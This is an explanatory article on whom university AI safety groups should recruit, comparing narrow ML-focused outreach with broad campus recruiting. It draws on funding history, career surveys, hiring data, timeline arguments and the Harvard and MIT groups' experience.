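# Whom university AI safety groups should recruit: strong machine learning students or the whole campus

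## What university AI safety groups do and what an organizer has to choose

A university AI safety group is a student club that introduces its members to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and helps some of them into jobs that aim to reduce those risks. The jobs include technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, as well as work in policy, law, security and running organizations. Organizers call their own work field-building, which means bringing people, skills and money into AI safety rather than doing the research or policy work itself. They disagree about whom to recruit. Some concentrate on students already strong in machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, while others try to reach the whole campus, including students of policy and philosophy.

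### How a student passes through a group

A student usually first hears about the group through an advertisement, such as a mailing-list email, a stall at a club fair, or an announcement in a lecture. In autumn 2026, the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia scheduled an interest meeting with dinner for August 26 and set a September 6 deadline for applications to two introductory courses, one in AI safety and one in AI policy.

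Groups call such a course an intro fellowship. A small cohort usually meets once a week for six to ten weeks to read and discuss together. Many early groups used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) that the researcher Richard Ngo first put together in January 2021. *AI safety university groups* (2022), an early guide for organizers, describes weekly meetings of an hour and a half for four to six participants and a facilitator, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. The course starts with an introduction to ML, then covers the case that AI could threaten human survival and the problem of supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to check, and ends with careers in the field. Participants don't need a background in computer science, though it helps.

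Many people stop after the intro fellowship, and those who stay active are the group's engaged members. Groups often require members to have completed the fellowship; some then admit everyone who asks, and others choose among applicants. Members get reading groups, socials and retreats. Some groups also offer an upskilling programme, which teaches the practical skills of AI safety research, often with the ARENA coding curriculum. Some run their own research projects, but experienced mentors are scarce on most campuses, so organizers commonly send members to outside programmes instead. One is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), run by the nonprofit Kairos. Kairos (2024) describes it as a part-time online programme in which participants spend three months on a technical or governance project under a mentor, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week.

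*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives several accounts of people who went from a university group into AI safety work. Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard AI safety group's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. He then applied to MATS, a mentored research programme, did it at Redwood, and took time off from his degree to keep working there. Kaufman thinks he might not have found his way into the field without the club. Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of field-building, acknowledges that the stories are hand-picked, so they illustrate the route but don't show how many students complete it.

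According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that helps students start new groups, it is not uncommon for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. Kairos (2026) now estimates that its most promising participants take 5 to 9 months to start doing useful work, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. The newer estimate covers perhaps the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30 percent of the student organizers Kairos supports, not ordinary participants in an intro fellowship.

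### Where the groups came from and who pays for them

Most early groups grew inside effective altruism clubs. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money, and AI risk is one of several causes its members take up. The guide *AI safety university groups* counted more than 80 effective altruism groups at universities worldwide in 2022, but only 16 groups with significant AI safety activity, most of them effective altruism clubs. Nine universities had run the AGI Safety Fundamentals course on alignment in the preceding semester, including Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Georgia Tech. Only a handful of groups offered anything on governance. Part of the reason for a separate club was marketing. According to the guide, "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to AI to an average computer science student.

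The number of groups rose from 16 to about 30 by November 2022, and by 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups worldwide. When Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative in July 2026, they found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. That count covers only top US universities, so it can't be compared with the 2024 worldwide count to measure growth over those two years. Chin and Rodskog had each founded a group, and they think many people capable of starting one have never considered it or do not know that help exists.

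In mid-2022, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, took over the funding of student groups from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports effective altruism clubs. It paid for food, posters, retreats and student organizers' time. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that the effective altruism groups would go back to the Centre and that stipends would end for undergraduate organizers but not for graduate students. Open Philanthropy's surveys had found that stipends made organizers more motivated and led them to put in more hours, and that this effect was substantive but not enormous. But organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments.

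In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the rest of the programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, on the grounds that organizers do better with more active support than a large grantmaker had given them. Kairos had taken over a mentoring scheme for organizers the year before, and its Pathfinder Fellowship now provides both mentoring and funding. Under the terms Kairos described at the handover, a group gets $500 to start with, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organizer drafts with a mentor's help. The organizer also gets regular calls with that mentor and access to a library of articles on running a group. Kairos says Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to cover two years of all its programmes.

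Most undergraduate organizers, then, have a budget for dinner but aren't paid for their time. Chin and Rodskog say the two main downsides of founding a group are the time it takes and the discomfort of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. They add that the students best suited to the job are often busy with other ambitious plans. Much of the argument over recruiting is about how organizers should use their limited time.

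### The 2023 survey

Field-builders often defend university groups with a single finding. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, for example, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. Open Philanthropy ran the survey, and Bergal published figures from it in March 2026.

The table covers 329 people. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. All were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. Bergal writes that in one section they named, without a list to choose from, the four influences that were "most important to their current career trajectory". Anything could count, including "my partner". The team sorted the replies into categories by hand. University groups came first,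 named by 82 people (25 percent). Sixty-six (20 percent) named the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, 38 (12 percent) named effective altruism conferences, and 37 (11 percent) named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk.

"Most common" therefore means that one respondent in four put a university group in the top four. Bergal cautions that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations, which would tend to overstate the influence of field-building. Bergal also notes that respondents knew the questions came from a funder of such programmes and may have had those programmes in mind, and that the answers mainly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. There were hardly any separate AI safety groups in those years, so many of the 82 must have been thinking of an effective altruism club. The figure is decent evidence that student clubs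 can change careers, but weak evidence about a new AI safety group.

Even a perfect sample would not settle whom to recruit, because the survey covers only people already in the field or close to it. It misses the students who spent a term with a group and never got that far. Suppose one group works with 20 ML students, another works with 200 students from every department, and three people from each end up in AI safety. A survey of the field would find three former members of each group, so the groups would look equally effective. An organizer needs to know that the first group placed 3 out of 20 and the second 3 out of 200, how many hours each group spent, and how many of the six would have entered the field anyway. The published table also doesn't break down the 82 people by what they had studied.

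Kairos took the more useful approach of starting with its records of past participants and searching for where they are now. It found around 80 in full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Kairos believes it is mainly responsible for a large share of these careers, but grants that this is harder to establish than the jobs themselves. The total covers all of its programmes and isn't broken down by field of study, so an organizer can't use it to decide whether to recruit computer science students or law students.

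### The choices inside "narrow or broad"

An organizer can be narrow or broad in choosing whom to advertise to, whom to admit, and whom to spend time on afterwards. Targeted outreach means advertising to students chosen for their skills, for example through advanced computer science and mathematics classes. Broad outreach means advertising to students of many majors, for example through campus-wide mailing lists and club fairs. Selective admission means accepting only some applicants, however they heard about the programme.

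The choice about time is easy to overlook because it seldom involves a form or a deadline. Organizers make it whenever they decide whom to invite to a retreat or remind about an application. Gabriel Wu, who later directed the Harvard group and now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that older students at Harvard had picked him out early and "made sure to bump me to apply to things". Wu thinks this made him much more likely to end up in a research bootcamp that shaped his career. A group whose courses are open to all can still be very selective about which students get its organizers' time.

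A hypothetical group emails all 20,000 students at its university, gets 150 applications, admits 24 people in four cohorts of six, and invites the eight keenest to a weekend retreat at the end of term. It has advertised to the whole campus but spent nearly all of its teaching time on 24 people. Conversely, the 2022 guide advised organizers to publicize the intro fellowship to computer science students, although the course required no computer science experience.

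The three choices also differ in how much work they create. Emailing 20,000 people takes little more work than emailing 200, but teaching more students takes many more hours. If the invented group had admitted all 150 applicants in cohorts of six, it would have needed 25 cohorts and, at an hour and a half each, more than 37 hours of facilitated meetings a week. With broad outreach, somebody also has to read 150 applications and make a guess about each. The drawback of targeted outreach is harder to see, because an organizer can look again at last term's rejected applicants but has no list of the philosophy students who would have applied if they had received the email.

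"Broad" can mean many majors, many students or many kinds of AI concern, and a group can have any one of these without the others. A club that advertises in every computer science lecture at a large technical university may fill a hall with students of one major. A reading group of ten may include a lawyer, a biologist and two philosophers. The Pathfinder Fellowship is broad in the concerns it covers, since it accepts organizers of groups on technical safety, AI policy, AI security and AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter. The Virginia group's AI policy course widens the range of topics and may well attract other majors, but computer science students can take it too.

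Organizers who report that their group "went broad" and that its discussions got worse may be describing any of these. If the group had too many students for its facilitators, the organizers could make admission stricter. If the syllabus covered too many topics, they could shorten it. They could make either change without turning away philosophy students.

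## Deciding whom the group is for

Organizers who favour narrow recruiting usually point to how hard technical AI safety jobs are to get, while those who favour broad recruiting point to the jobs that organizations struggle to fill. Both arguments depend on claims about which people the field lacks. Much of the evidence comes from people who run training programmes or are trying to hire, so it helps to know who is making each claim.

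### A hundred applicants for each technical job

In 2022, when many organizers of effective altruism clubs were considering turning them into AI safety groups, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued against it. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research had drawn about 100 applicants per position. The writer thought that most applicants were underqualified and that better ones would lead to more hiring, but expected interest in the field to grow faster than the number of jobs. The writer argued that a club would struggle to survive if fewer than one in a hundred members could get a job in its subject, and that widening the community would bring quickly diminishing returns because the qualifications were so narrow. The writer wanted organizers to stop building clubs and work on getting suitable people into specific jobs.

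One commenter replied that the two employers' advertisements listed almost no hard requirements, so a huge number of people could apply. If 90 of the 100 applicants lack some basic skill, a qualified applicant's chance is one in ten. The commenter added that general AI clubs do well on many campuses even though good AI jobs are also hard to get. Another commenter defended the vague advertisements, pointing out that three leaders in AI safety had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree. Strict requirements might have put such people off.

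Competition has since become much tougher. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. Over the same period its participants' coding scores and mentor ratings rose. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a 2026 count of public job advertisements at eight AI safety organizations, found that 6 percent of openings were accessible to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and misses jobs that people fill through their networks.

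*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organizations and field-builders have published about hiring, traces these constraints to a lack of senior researchers. With few people available to supervise beginners, employers look for hires who can already work alone. The field is especially short of research managers, who needn't be great researchers themselves.

The 2022 argument has therefore become stronger, but it now counts against recruiting many ML students too. An undergraduate with ordinary ML skills competes with many others for few places. An exceptional undergraduate, or a doctoral student who can already run a project, has much better prospects. Organizers can't easily tell in advance who is exceptional, which is one reason some of them search widely.

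Strong ML students can also end up in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. When Kairos published its 2026 plans, a commenter asked how it would avoid helping AI companies move faster. A group organizer replied that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it, because safety is more neglected. For example, if there were 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, adding ten to each group would double the number of safety researchers but increase the number of capabilities researchers by only about 11 percent. This is a good trade if the ratio between the two groups matters most, but a worse one if the danger comes mainly from the speed of AI progress.

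### The shortage of generalists

A generalist is someone who runs programmes, operations or organizations in AI safety and doesn't mainly do research. In April 2026 Kairos argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* that generalists had become harder to find than researchers. It expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven programmes for other work to train around 300. The research total includes policy researchers, while the 300 includes journalists, entrepreneurs, people entering government and Pathfinder's student organizers, most of whom still want to do research. Kairos estimated that only 5 to 10 generalists a year were being hired into field-building.

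These counts alone don't establish a shortage, because training seven or eight researchers for every non-researcher would roughly preserve the field's current ratio. Kairos also estimated that a few thousand researchers and a few hundred non-researchers work in AI safety today. The hiring evidence is more persuasive. According to Kairos, research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

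Kairos based this on its own hiring, two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people. It was also using the same post to promote the Generator Residency, a three-month training programme for 15 to 30 generalists that it was launching with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports the same difficulty in hiring, but the reviewer had come through the field-building track of a Constellation fellowship and relied heavily on a few organizations' publications. Employers probably do struggle to fill these jobs, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

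An organizer can't tell from a shortage of generalists which majors to recruit. Kairos thinks organizations can hire experienced outsiders for finance, law and human resources, but need people who know the field for programme management. Most student organizers study computer science or something close to it, and many aim for research partly because it pays better. A group could produce more generalists by giving these students retreats to run. One commenter on the Kairos post, who runs educational programmes, had found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. Commenters on the review pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have been training organizers for decades. On a campus, the closest equivalent to those organizers may be the students who already run other clubs.

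The shortage of grantmakers may help a few recent graduates, but it is a weak reason to recruit hundreds of undergraduates. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, estimated that a new hire would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Commenting on that post, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled asking the grantmaker Julian Hazell why charities didn't simply hire bright young people. Hazell answered that they needed relatively senior people, with perhaps six years of work experience. Yet Hazell's first full-time AI safety job, straight after graduate school, was as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving.

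The job market may also change before a new student enters it. Later in 2026, Kairos reported that field-builders had already shifted a lot of effort towards generalists and that MATS had opened a track for founders and field-builders.

### Policy students

The case for recruiting policy students rests on the kind of work governments and think tanks need. For this work, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists knowledge of how agencies and legislatures operate, the ability to work with people who disagree, and clear writing for non-experts. Some government jobs also require a policy or law degree, so a computer science student can't fill them. The reviewer found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work. Most had plenty of applications, but at least a few left places unfilled, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

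Unpublished evidence in the review suggests that governance employers most want experienced political operators and people who combine technical knowledge with policy skills. Few undergraduates are either, so an organizer should not assume a general demand for politics majors. Many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance. The reviewer found almost no recent public data on governance hiring and was less certain about this part of the field than about any other.

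To develop the combined profile, a group could teach each kind of student what the other already knows. Law and policy students could get a solid grounding in how AI systems are trained and tested, while computer science students could practice writing for a public official. Governments regularly ask for written comments on proposed policies, and both kinds of student could draft these together, which resembles think-tank work.

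### Philosophy and social science students

Philosophers can work on how an AI system should make decisions, what it would mean for one to have goals, and what people owe to a system that might have interests. Most openings for this work are for people with advanced training. FIG (2025), a part-time research fellowship, offered 5 to 10 hours of work a week on its Philosophy for Safe AI projects. It sought postgraduates in philosophy and computer science, specialists in decision and game theory, people with ML experience, and well-read generalists with a record of good writing. A philosophy undergraduate might fit the last description, but would compete with people several years ahead.

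*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article by the OpenAI researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, called for people who could run experiments in which participants judge arguments made by AI systems or stand in for the systems. The work suited people with doctorates who could also program, a narrower group than the title suggests. A computational cognitive scientist who looked for such jobs a few years later thought that at most two came up each year. Social scientists also survey AI researchers and the public, study the economic effects of AI, and advise governments. A lawyer who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government found the sociologists on those projects extremely useful.

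PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a fellowship that has sought researchers from outside computer science. It reported that its 20 fellows in 2022 included about five from philosophy, two from economics and one from computational social science, with most of the others from the natural sciences. The people behind Refine, a programme with a similar aim, said that both programmes had partly failed to find the range of perspectives they wanted. By 2023, PIBBSS said its typical fellows had a doctorate or were close to one, and it was moving towards more concrete research directions. In 2024, it reported that several early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety. One of the results it highlighted was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It also planned to restore a better balance of research directions.

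This record shows that established academics from other fields can move into AI safety. It is little evidence that a second-year sociology student could do the same, because the student has no research training. For most undergraduates in these subjects, governance and generalist work are more accessible routes into the field. A group that recruits them should tell them this early, before they spend a year preparing for philosophical research posts, of which there are very few.

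### Ordinary supporters

All the arguments so far are about members as future employees. A group might also recruit people who will never work on AI but will vote, write to a representative or talk to their families about it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the online AI magazine Transformer, makes this case. It describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that drew at most a couple of hundred people, although polls find widespread unease about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the laws. McCoy thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance and children's safety will bring out more people than extinction will. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities.

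The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement built on everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, the concern it most needs to keep. Demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, may make poor policy. Leicht also fears that a badly run popular campaign would squander the credibility of AI safety experts and the mild public support that regulation already has. Transformer answers that existential risk ranked last among AI worries in every demographic group in a 2025 poll, so the issue may need a broad coalition to get onto the agenda at all. Leicht's worry remains, since a coalition could easily drop a concern with so little support.

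Students could help with this, but they are unlikely to be a cross-section of the public. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a 2025 guide by an organizer, warns that most universities lean left and that student campaigns could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause. The guide also notes that Open Philanthropy's funding terms barred groups from political activity and lobbying. Kairos now funds most groups, so organizers should check its terms before planning a campaign. One good public talk, rather than an eight-week course, may be enough for a supporter, and it leaves facilitators free to teach the students who want to go further.

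### How timelines change the choice

Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work. The *Short Timelines Strategy*, an organizer's guide, cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in early 2025 gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. The guide argues that AI systems would do most safety research after that point, so people need to be trained before then. It advises groups to concentrate on graduate students, professors and others who could contribute within two or three years, and to admit only highly skilled people to upskilling programmes. It also favours governance, where newcomers can catch up faster because there is less earlier work to learn. Technically skilled students who couldn't contribute to safety research within three years might work in governance instead.

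The sooner AI takes over most research, the more it matters how much training a student still needs. Suppose a first-year student needs two years of training and a graduate student needs six months to change direction. If AI takes over most research in three years, the first-year contributes one year of work and the graduate student two and a half. If it takes ten years, the first-year contributes eight years and the graduate student nine and a half, so the difference hardly matters.

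*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv, 2025), about the group at Georgia Tech, estimates that a good first-year needs at least two years to become technically employable, while most graduate students only need to refocus their research. The group planned to spend less time training new undergraduates and more on graduate students. It still wanted first-years in its introductory courses, which take few resources to run, because first-years are open to new ideas and can help run the group for several years.

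A commenter on the *Short Timelines Strategy* disputed the low estimate of undergraduates. The commenter wrote that people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety, and that over a two-year window undergraduates will often look more promising than graduate students. The guide's author accepted this as encouraging news, because undergraduates are easier to involve. Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants need 5 to 9 months, which supports the commenter, but only for a selected minority. In the example above, a student who needed nine months would contribute for two and a quarter years before the three-year deadline, nearly as long as the graduate student.

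A second commenter regretted much of the time they spent founding an AI safety club, having since achieved more through direct work, and advised organizers to consider putting their own careers first. The guide already partly supports this advice. It notes that organizers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of university groups, and suggests that organizers who do research run only activities that help their research, such as a reading group on papers they already wanted to read.

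An organizer at the University of Chicago argued that groups should plan for students who stay in school and for timelines of five years or longer. The organizer reasoned that a beginner probably needs at least three years to reach a good research organization, and that student groups have the most influence if AI develops slowly. The organizer also thought that the students most worried about short timelines tend to drop out and start work, as three had done at Chicago. The organizer admitted to considering short timelines much less likely than most organizers do.

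Some people in the field still expected very short timelines in 2026. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, when a student who started university in autumn 2026 would be in their second or third year. Kairos wrote in its post on generalists that AI could plausibly automate safety research sooner than most other work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, recent advances in AI are already shifting demand towards senior researchers, and the field will probably need fewer and fewer junior ones.

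A long ML course is therefore probably less worthwhile for a typical first-year than it was in 2022, at least as preparation for a junior research job. Commenters disagree about how far to take this. The commenter with the 2028 forecast guessed that half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another commenter replied that the field has most of its impact by helping people understand the situation and very little through research, and that newcomers can use AI models to fill gaps in their skills. The first commenter answered that newcomers who can't help with research will still find it hard to get mentors, though less so in policy and communications.

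First-years still need enough ML to spot a bad experiment, direct an AI agent and explain a result to an official. A short course followed by a real project could teach them that. Months of coding exercises make more sense for students who are already close to doing research.

### What funders ask for

Funders say more about what organizers should be like than about which students they should recruit. The Pathfinder Fellowship requires applicants to lead a group or plan to found one, to have a strong interest in AI safety, and to know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. The criteria don't mention ML skill or field of study. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) invited applications from organizers of technical or policy groups anywhere in the world. When the programme began, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* required effective altruism groups to apply elsewhere.

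The AI Safety Seeding Initiative uses a short call to screen potential founders for commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and available time. Its priority list includes small liberal arts colleges such as Grinnell and Bowdoin as well as large research universities, which suggests that it doesn't consider a large ML department essential. However, it doesn't tell the new groups whom to admit.

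An earlier planning document, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023), leaned more towards technical skills. It set out plans for the mentoring scheme that later became part of Pathfinder. Covarrubias thought AI safety groups needed technical training that effective altruism groups did not, and wanted to try training organizers in ML. The document also proposed modelling how well outreach to professors and graduate students works. It left open how far to look for organizers outside effective altruism, partly because this depended on how high a standard to set for them.

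Kairos has broader plans after raising $50 million. It wants to start groups at more top universities, pay regional organizers to support several groups each, and fund more student-run events. It is also expanding its work with generalists and starting an incubator, partly because it sees too little support for founders of non-technical projects. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says many of the extra applications are weaker, though the number of strong ones has also grown.

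These plans suggest that a governance track or a good record of producing generalists would not count against a group applying for money, but this is an inference, since Kairos hasn't published a preferred mix of majors. An organizer with a Pathfinder mentor can ask directly before changing a recruitment plan to suit a funder.

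## How groups recruit and select technically strong students

In autumn 2022, student organizers at Harvard and MIT set out to recruit people already strong in computer science and mathematics. In about three months, one reading group of about 15 students grew into two large clubs, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). The organizers described their methods, results and mistakes in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022).

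### How Harvard and MIT found their students

HAIST's first members came from much more general outreach. In the semester before the club began, Harvard students gave away copies of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to human survival, and ran reading groups and weekly dinners on existential risk. One of HAIST's founders then wrote individually to people known to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. Members had to be considering a career in alignment research, but they could start with very different levels of knowledge. The founder credited much of the club's success to the earlier outreach, because it meant there were already interested people to invite. A new group that starts with narrow recruiting can't count on the same response.

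The autumn campaign was more targeted. Organizers advertised on the websites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and through degree programmes and related student clubs. They also asked well-connected students to recommend the course to friends by direct message. Many of these friendships had formed in problem-set groups, so the messages tended to reach other students taking hard technical classes.

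The emails presented alignment mainly as a set of unusual technical problems that were also extremely important. Organizers worked hard on the wording and rewrote the emails for different audiences. HAIST's founder and director, Alexander Davies, made much the same pitch to The Harvard Crimson in March 2023, calling AI safety "an interesting technical problem" that might also be one of the most important of our time.

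All but one of the facilitators had done research on the subject they taught, and most were doctoral students. The organizers had signed up most of them over the summer. The organizers thought these facilitators improved the discussions and made the course more credible. Meetings lasted two hours, with food provided, and included time to read, so participants had no homework. When a reading didn't work well for the groups that met early in the week, the organizers tried to replace it before the other groups met.

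Organizers introduced participants who had both technical skill and strong interest to professional researchers, and invited many of them to one of two retreats. In total, 85 people attended the retreats. Guests came from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. At each retreat, several participants said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field such as policy.

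Few groups could do all of this. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them almost full time, and HAIST had its own office. The organizers advised smaller groups to make one or two programmes very good before adding others.

### What came of the first semester

Over 230 people applied to the introductory course. About 130 enrolled in 13 groups, and about 60 of those students (46 percent) were still attending when the organizers published their update. Two AI governance fellowships kept 14 of their 15 original participants (93 percent).

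The gap between the governance and technical retention rates is too wide to be luck, but the rates aren't comparable. A commenter from Stanford suspected that most of the 15 governance participants were already interested in AI governance and that a larger intake would have retained a smaller share. The governance groups were also smaller, with seven or eight people each, while the technical groups had ten. The technical figure also combines Harvard with MIT, where a much larger share of participants dropped out. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* later reported a similar difference, with 85 percent retention in policy courses and 50 percent in technical courses, so the pattern may not be limited to Harvard's 15 participants.

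The organizers weren't sure why MIT students left, but suggested it might be because MAIA started late, had no office, and enrolled fewer groups of friends, or because MIT students disliked reading groups. MIT students had received the same kind of advertising and the same technical pitch, so these don't guarantee that people stay.

MAIA also made the mistake of spending too much time on beginners. Its organizers had planned to do more ML training and research, but changed course when they got more good applicants than expected. The group held no advanced meetings for existing members until late in the term. A research programme for 20 students launched only in late October, so most of them did little research. The organizers also felt disorganized and often didn't know which of them was doing what.

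The syllabus may have put off the students the organisers most wanted. Many participants named recent work on interpretability as their favourite part, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left.

Attendance doesn't show who went on to do useful work. Later results are encouraging but hard to trace back to recruiting. In its review of summer 2024, HAIST, by then renamed the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), counted more than 24 technical papers and governance works by its members (AISST, 2024). Undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of them, but some of these students would probably have done research without the club.

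### What the two groups ask for in 2026

AISST now recruits policy students as well as technical ones, through separate courses. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* expects applicants to know basic ML concepts, such as how a neural network learns from examples. For the spring 2026 round, the club said it had typically received over a hundred applications a semester and accepted about half. The answers containing these figures list no round after autumn 2023, so the figures may be old.

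AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* covers subjects including export controls on AI chips, legal liability and competition with China. It requires no previous policy work, and past participants have come from law, public policy and political science as well as technical fields. AISST again accepted about half of more than 100 applicants. Students can take both courses. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* recommends AISST's fellowships as one of three places for law students to start.

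To become a member of AISST, a student must normally finish one of the two courses and then submit a technical or policy application. In 2025 AISST reported about 95 members from Harvard's undergraduate college and its graduate schools, including law, government and business. Carson Ezell, a philosophy undergraduate, led AISST's policy research, according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*, a list of participants in a research programme.

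According to *Get Involved*, anyone can apply to MIT AI Alignment's (MAIA's) introductory course for autumn 2026, though MIT students get preference. MAIA encourages people with ML experience to apply but doesn't require it. The eight-week course includes some policy, but MAIA directs students who want a full policy course to Harvard's. Membership is harder to get, since applicants need to have taken the introductory course or have equivalent experience, and the application takes about an hour. Members get an office, computing resources and technical training with paid teaching assistants. Outside term time, MAIA also helps run a bootcamp that requires only Python and introductory linear algebra.

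Neither club now limits itself to the students it targeted in 2022. Both admit a fairly wide range of people at the start and do more of their selecting at the membership stage, after seeing most applicants in discussion for eight weeks.

### Imitating a career club

Around the time of the Harvard and MIT campaign, a former marketing lead for Columbia's effective altruism club proposed copying the more demanding model of ML @ Berkeley, a club at the University of California. One of the Columbia club's posters had invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. It brought in applicants, but not talented ML students. The organizer concluded that ambitious students want to build careers more than to have philosophical discussions.

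ML @ Berkeley admitted around 7 percent of applicants, and its roughly 50 members spent 15 unpaid hours a week on projects and courses. Some of the projects became published papers. Its *Policies* for new members set out compulsory two-hour lectures, weekly quizzes and homework due no more than four days late. Demanding work like this helps organizers identify talent, because they can let many students try research and invest in those who do well instead of guessing from applications.

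A group at the University of Southern California tried something similar and attracted 30 students with strong ML backgrounds in its first semester. One of its organizers reported that members liked the coding assignments more than the conceptual readings. But a good number of members were still not convinced that AI threatened human survival, and the organizer planned to add more material on the subject.

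That result bears on the main objection, raised by an organizer at Oxford. Many ML students want research projects, whatever the topic, so a club that offers projects to all of them may spend its time training people for capabilities research. A HAIST organizer wrote in a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that many students in its research programme seemed excited about AI and not very interested in safety. The HAIST organizer saw some benefit in this, since a club might change the minds of people who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, but didn't want to spend resources teaching ML to those who would do that work anyway.

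Oxford's remedy was to offer research projects only after an introductory course on safety. The Berkeley proposal favoured a technical training programme with coding and research papers, in which organizers would get to know the participants and consider their concern about safety when assigning research places. It also suggested that the club's social life might do the most to make members care about safety, if they talked about AI risk often and had safety researchers to dinner. HAIST's organizer recommended starting with several weeks of safety material, so that students who didn't care about it would leave before the technical part.

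This last remedy conflicts with HAIST's list of mistakes, in which the organizers regretted making people wait seven weeks for the technical material. The long wait helped the group if the students who left early were indifferent to safety, but hurt it if they were good researchers who were bored. Attendance figures don't show which kind of student left, but an organizer could find out a lot by writing to the people who stopped coming. As a compromise, a group could teach a technical result in the second week that also shows a safety problem. Specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the letter of its instructions in a way its designers didn't want, would be a good choice and was another favourite with HAIST's participants.

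The full Berkeley model also takes more time than most students will give. In August 2024, around 15 organizers voted on a list of claims at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. They voted 7 to 2.5 (some results include half votes) against requiring hands-on work such as coding in introductory courses, because they worried that few participants would complete exercises at home. They voted 7 to 5 in favour of research projects after the introductory course, though groups that had run their own projects had mixed success at best.

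### How to word the pitch

The wording of an advertisement affects who applies, and organizers' advice on it has changed. The 2022 guide to founding AI safety groups suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to seem more mainstream. HAIST and MAIA also put technical interest first in their advertising that year, although their courses discussed the dangers. At the 2024 workshop, organizers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risks.

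AISST has moved in the same direction. AISST's *Our Mission* opens with the aim of reducing catastrophic risks from AI and quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement, which compares the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. AISST's advertisement *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* (2025) calls these risks "one of the most important problems of our time". Now that hundreds of AI experts and public figures have signed the Center's statement, a student club probably has less to fear from saying such things than it did in 2022.

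The organizers at the workshop, however, voted 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible" in outreach if that meant sounding doomy. The result is awkward because few organizers would defend being untruthful. The discussion suggests that they cared about tone and saw many possible wordings between "existential risks" and "risks from advanced AI".

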